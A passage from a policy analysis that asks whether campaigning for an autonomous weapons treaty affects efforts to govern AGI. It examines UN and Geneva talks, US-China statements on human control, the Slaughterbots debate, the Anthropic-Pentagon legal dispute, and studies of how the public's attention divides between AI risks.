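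Campaigners put more of the blame on the consensus rule. The rule did shape the text, since nearly 100 countries wanted binding negotiations and did not get them. But a majority vote could not have made the United States and Russia join the resulting treaty, and the absence of the United States would matter even more in a treaty on AGI.

Chatham House warns that consensus at the UN could also push AI agreements towards the lowest common denominator. Talks could avoid this by starting with the few countries able to build the most capable systems. Any of them could still refuse to join, but countries without such systems could not hold up an agreement. Russia did more than any other country to weaken the November text, but its companies are not among the leading AI developers, so its refusal would matter less in talks on AGI than it did in Geneva.

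China's position would matter much more, but it is largely unclear from the record. China declined to back the statement in Spain, yet it was not among the five countries that voted against negotiations in October.

A more hopeful interpretation is that most of the world is forming a norm without the major powers. Support grew from 42 states to 76 in a year, and the votes in New York were lopsided. But this support is weaker than it appears from the counts. France and Germany both signed the 2025 statement of readiness to negotiate, which did not say whether the result should be binding, and a year later both preferred something weaker than a protocol. The October resolution also called only for "an instrument".

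The value of such a norm for AGI would depend on which countries held it. Most countries could not build AGI, but a few could put real pressure on developers elsewhere because they supply things those developers need. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Japan and South Korea provide other essential equipment and memory chips. However, Japan and South Korea were reportedly among the states that resisted binding rules in November.

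### The separation of military and civilian AI

Lessons from Geneva would spread most easily through institutions that deal with both weapons and civilian AI, but governments have mostly kept the two separate. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to the non-military domain. Links are weak even within military affairs, where the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2025) thinks states may be missing an opportunity to align the autonomous weapons talks with wider discussions of military AI.

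The separation between civilian AI talks and the Geneva weapons talks limits what a weapons treaty could do for AGI governance. It also limits the damage if the Geneva talks fail, because civilian talks can continue while Geneva is deadlocked. But the separation fits the technology less and less well, because companies sell the same kind of general-purpose model to offices and armies. IANS, citing the Washington Post, reported that American forces used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. A serious agreement on advanced AI would therefore have to deal with military customers at some point.

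The one fairly clear case of influence between the two fields ran from general AI policy to weapons, the opposite direction to the one in the precedent claim. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. Six weeks later the American delegation gave much the same reason for opposing the resolution on military AI. Hostility to governing AI in general seems to have made it harder to reach agreement on its military uses.

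### Precedents in the proposals for advanced AI

The best-known proposals for limiting advanced AI treat autonomous weapons as a separate problem or leave them out. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which scientists and public figures launched at the UN in September 2025, gives lethal autonomous weapons as an example of what states might prohibit, alongside AI control of nuclear weapons and AI that copies itself. It cites the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons as evidence that rivals can agree on such limits.

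The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that greatly exceeds human abilities until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The statement is about thirty words long and cites no precedent. But FLI also co-sponsored a forum in New York in September 2026 at which ministers called for negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2026). FLI's involvement in both efforts is poor evidence that one helped the other, because its people were concerned about AGI before the weapons campaign had achieved anything.

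Longer proposals need a way to detect violations, so they draw on arms control treaties that have inspectors. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and track the chips used for it. The agreement is based mainly on nuclear and chemical arms control. The Geneva drafts would have been little use as a model for detecting violations because they did not provide for inspectors.

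The lack of citations in AGI proposals is only weak evidence against the claim that a treaty would set a precedent, because there is no treaty to cite. It is stronger evidence against the claim that the talks are useful even when they fail. People writing AGI proposals could have drawn on twelve years of definitions and draft rules, but they seem to have borrowed little beyond the general idea of human control.

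### What American and Chinese leaders have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls this the most significant advance in otherwise modest talks between the two countries on AI. The White House included the agreement in its written account of the meeting, but the leaders signed no treaty and set up no way to verify compliance.

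Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026 and put even less in writing. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reported that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details.

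Bessent's version contrasts with American conduct in Geneva, where two months earlier US diplomats had helped to delete human review of AI-selected targets from a non-binding report. There was a similar contrast in November 2025, when the General Assembly committee voted by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution that asked nuclear-armed states to keep humans in ultimate control of their nuclear weapons. The United States voted against it, a year after Biden had affirmed the same principle with Xi. The change of administration explains part of this, but under Trump too, American officials have been more willing to endorse human control in talks with China than in a UN text. This supports Ruhl's case for starting with measures between two rivals.

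The weapons campaign did not clearly influence either statement. The 2024 statement has an obvious source in nuclear policy. The United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and fears of accidental launch go back to the early Cold War. The campaign may have supplied some of the language, since Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 and "human control" has since become a standard term in military AI diplomacy. The campaign's influence is more plausible in the Shenzhen talks, which went beyond nuclear weapons, but a shared phrase does not show that it changed either leader's mind.

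## Evidence on credibility with defence establishments and on public attention

If the campaign for a weapons treaty has made defence officials lose trust in AI safety advocates, the campaigners who deal with those officials should have noticed. Russell, one of these campaigners, has described several of his encounters with defence officials. He is not a neutral witness, but he is frank about what went wrong.

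### Russell's encounters with officials

Russell's 2015 address to the CCW annoyed the Americans and British. In it, he tried to appeal to their self-interest by arguing that swarms of small autonomous weapons would threaten strong countries too. He reasoned, as he recounts in Issues in Science and Technology, that an armed quadcopter could be smaller than a tin of shoe polish, that a shipping container could hold a million of them, and that nobody would need to supervise each one.

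He suspects that the two delegations objected to protect their military lead. If he is right, they disagreed with him about their interests and may not have thought him ignorant, and any advocate of a ban would have met the same resistance.

Russell told Crowder (2017) about another meeting, in which a very senior American defence official who had consulted experts assured Russell that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the computer in the Terminator films. The official had misunderstood Russell, who wanted to discuss people using drones for mass killing. In this case, a popular idea about AI takeover got in the way of the argument about weapons, which is the reverse of what the sceptics fear.

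The campaigners responded by separating the two subjects. *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence* (Weber, 2023) quotes a 2018 article in which Russell, Aguirre and two colleagues wrote that the "Skynet thing" was completely unconnected to the risk of people using autonomous weapons for mass destruction. Russell has also written that a conscious, malicious Skynet was never a real problem. He does believe that humanity could lose control of AI, for reasons that require neither consciousness nor malice. But an official who heard only the reassurance could easily conclude that AI takeover is a fantasy, so the effort to make the weapons campaign sound sober may have made it harder to warn about AGI.

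### The argument over *Slaughterbots*

Russell hoped to clear up such misunderstandings with *Slaughterbots*, a film of just under eight minutes that FLI paid for. In it, the head of an arms company demonstrates a tiny drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unidentified attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill American legislators and politically active students. The film premiered at the CCW in November 2017. The Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

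That estimate was badly wrong. Weber notes that by 2023 a Ukrainian company was announcing the use of autonomous drones. But treaty supporters had made a similar mistake. Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel peace laureates had said the weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years, while Russell's robotics colleagues said 18 months at most.

Paul Scharre's criticism was more damaging. Scharre, a former Army Ranger, had led the Pentagon working group that drafted its policy on autonomy in weapons, so defence officials had reason to trust his judgment. In an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, excerpted in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he wrote that the film worked well as propaganda but failed "miserably" as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters (2018) lists the four assumptions he rejected:

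- governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- there are no effective defences against them;
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and their colleague Ariel Conn published a point-by-point reply. In his second article, excerpted in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre thanked them for it and observed that people who agree on what is technologically feasible can still disagree about how institutions will react. Russell, for example, had told Crowder that the Pentagon had been looking for effective defences for more than a decade and that he knew of none, but Scharre expected governments to cope better than that.

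Scharre, a critic with a defence background, disliked the Future of Life Institute's film but still appeared on its podcast. In the episode, *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), he accepted a modest version of the precedent claim. He said that for anyone worried about more advanced AI, agreeing on some limits for autonomous weapons would probably be valuable even if the particular rules mattered little, because it would build working relationships and "institutional muscle memory". He pointed out that the people and organisations behind the campaign against killer robots had worked together on landmines and cluster munitions. Officials who disliked the film but never wrote about it may have been less forgiving.

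Scharre also said that existential risk from AI seldom came up in Washington policy circles. If he was right, FLI had little reputation on AGI to lose there in 2020. Losing credibility would matter more now that governments discuss the subject at summits.

### Agreement inside the defence world

Some senior people in defence have agreed with the campaigners' central principle. Roger Carr, then chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, said in 2016 that delegating decisions to kill to machines was "fundamentally wrong" and promised that his company would never allow it. In 2017 Paul Selva, the second-highest-ranking American officer, told Congress that he did not think it reasonable to let robots decide whether to take a human life. Both spoke before *Slaughterbots* appeared, so their remarks are not evidence of how the defence establishment received the film. Selva's view also did not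 lead the United States to support a treaty. Someone can believe that humans should make decisions to kill and still oppose a binding treaty that might constrain their own side more than its enemies.

In late 2019, Tegmark hosted advocates and opponents of the weapons, including experts with military backgrounds, at his house in Boston. They discussed the compromise on small anti-personnel drones. The meeting produced no agreement between governments, but he could hardly have convened it if campaigners had lost all credibility.

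Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, has come to support a ban on superintelligent AI. His 2026 guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, compares superintelligence with nuclear war. He wants Britain to prohibit its development at home, then build a coalition for a global ban. He had already signed the 2025 call for a prohibition organised by FLI, so FLI's decade of work on weapons evidently did not deter him.

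However, Browne does not mention autonomous weapons. He attributes his position to his work on nuclear disarmament and the warnings of leading AI scientists, so there is no clear sign that the weapons campaign changed his mind. He is also a retired politician, and RUSI notes that the views are his alone. His example shows that someone with a defence background can want a ban on superintelligence, but it does not show how many serving officials would agree.

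### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, shows what can happen when an AI developer refuses a military demand. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a detailed account of the dispute, and most of that account is uncontested.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or shut the model down. With the limits in place, the Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

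That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI would make possible. He acknowledged the Pentagon's expertise in its own operations and repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

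Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 27 February to accept, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

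Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some others had six months to do so. Hegseth announced the designation, barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and accused it of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. This is close to the spillover that sceptics of the weapons campaign fear, because Hegseth blamed one company's contract terms on the ideas of a wider movement.

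The refusal hurt Anthropic's business. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about dealing with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures took full effect. Meanwhile, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. One company's refusal may therefore do little to restrain the military if competitors are willing to supply what it refuses to.

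Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The courts reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Procurement law dating from 2010, aimed at sabotage by an "adversary" | Supply-chain security law of 2018 |
| Result | Struck down the designation | Upheld the designation by 2 votes to 1 |
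| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

Both decisions can stand, since the appeals court accepted the other court's conclusions under the narrower law. But the courts disagree about the government's motive, which matters for the credibility claim. Rita Lin, the judge in California, noted that nobody in the record had questioned Anthropic's trustworthiness until the dispute became public. The Pentagon's negotiator also emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day the company received formal notice of its designation, to say that a deal was very close. If Lin is right about the motive, people who publicly criticise military AI have reason to fear retaliation. The appeals court's account gives them less reason to fear it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over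 Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court found no causal link between Anthropic's exclusion and its advocacy of AI regulation.

The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in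 mid-November.

The Pentagon's defenders have a reasonable concern about depending on a supplier of critical AI that reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the August decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for an armed force. But a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

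The case shows that resisting military uses of AI can hurt even a company that objects politely and whose product the customer admires. But it is a weak test of the treaty campaign, because Anthropic was a supplier refusing a contract term and half of the dispute concerned surveillance. Hegseth objected above all to a private company having a veto over military operations, and that objection would not apply to a treaty the United States had chosen to join.

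The dispute did not end cooperation on advanced AI either. In April 2026 Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for cybersecurity, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. This counts against a general loss of trust, but it shows only that the government wanted a powerful product, whereas an agreement on AGI would require it to accept limits.

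### Does one AI risk crowd out another?

The claim about attention is easier to test by experiment than the one about credibility, because researchers can show people a message and then measure their concerns. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), which reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

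The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. They remained much more worried about the immediate harms.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction reduces concern about present problems, while the sceptics fear the reverse, that attention to drones reduces attention to AGI. The study's result makes it seem less likely in general that AI risks compete for attention, but a vivid present danger might displace a speculative one more easily than the other way round. Survey respondents can also say they are very worried about every risk, whereas a minister with little time for AI has to choose among them.

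Simmons-Edler and colleagues complained in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that autonomous weapons had recently received little attention compared with superintelligent AI, although they considered the danger from weapons nearer and less dependent on assumptions. If they are right, the campaign against autonomous weapons is unlikely to have drawn much attention away from AGI among AI researchers, though it might still do so among diplomats.

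Polls suggest that the public would support limits on both autonomous weapons and advanced AI. In an Ipsos survey for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published in 2021, 61% of adults across 28 countries opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 21% supported it. In a 2025 FLI survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The percentages are not comparable because the questions and populations differ. Organisations that wanted limits commissioned both polls, which measure agreement with a proposal and not whether anyone would vote, donate or write to a legislator because of it.

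### How campaigners divide their effort

FLI faces this trade-off because it works on both causes. Its leaders' time is probably a tighter constraint than money, since Politico reported in 2024 that FLI had received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than $660 million. Tegmark and Aguirre both defended *Slaughterbots* in print, and both have campaigned against a race to AGI.

FLI's open letters are rough evidence of whether the weapons campaign exhausted its supporters. The 2015 letter against autonomous weapons was signed by 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 others. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed FLI's letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so the institute still had an audience for AGI after eight years of campaigning on weapons. But ChatGPT's release four months earlier probably did more for the second letter's reach than FLI's work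 on weapons.

A breakdown of FLI's spending and staff time by cause would show how much effort goes to autonomous weapons, but not how much of that effort would otherwise have gone to AGI. A donor who cares about civilians in war might have given nothing to AGI work. A researcher who joined FLI to work on AI and spent two years on drones is a clearer loss to AGI work.

### What a direct test would look like

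None of this evidence directly measures whether the weapons campaign changes how officials receive warnings about AGI, but an experiment could. Researchers could ask several hundred serving officers and defence ministry staff to read the same short warning from FLI. One group would also read that FLI campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, another would also read that it works on nuclear risk, and a third would read only the warning. Both statements about FLI would be true, so the researchers would not have to deceive anyone.

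The participants would then rate the warning and decide whether to sign up for a real briefing on AGI. If those who had read about the weapons ban trusted the warning less and signed up less often than both other groups, the sceptics would have good evidence for their claim. American and British officials would be the most important participants, but officers from countries that support a treaty, such as Austria or Brazil, should take part too, because the campaign might raise FLI's standing there.

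To test attention, researchers could reverse Hoes and Gilardi's design by showing people headlines about autonomous weapons and then having them divide 100 points among several AI problems, so that giving more to one means giving less to another. Legislative staff and journalists would be better participants than the general public. Researchers could also use the CCW's calendar, which is set well in advance, to compare coverage of AGI in weeks when the Geneva talks are in the news with coverage in the weeks on either side. A regular fall during the talks would suggest that autonomous weapons crowd out AGI, while a rise would suggest that they draw attention to it.
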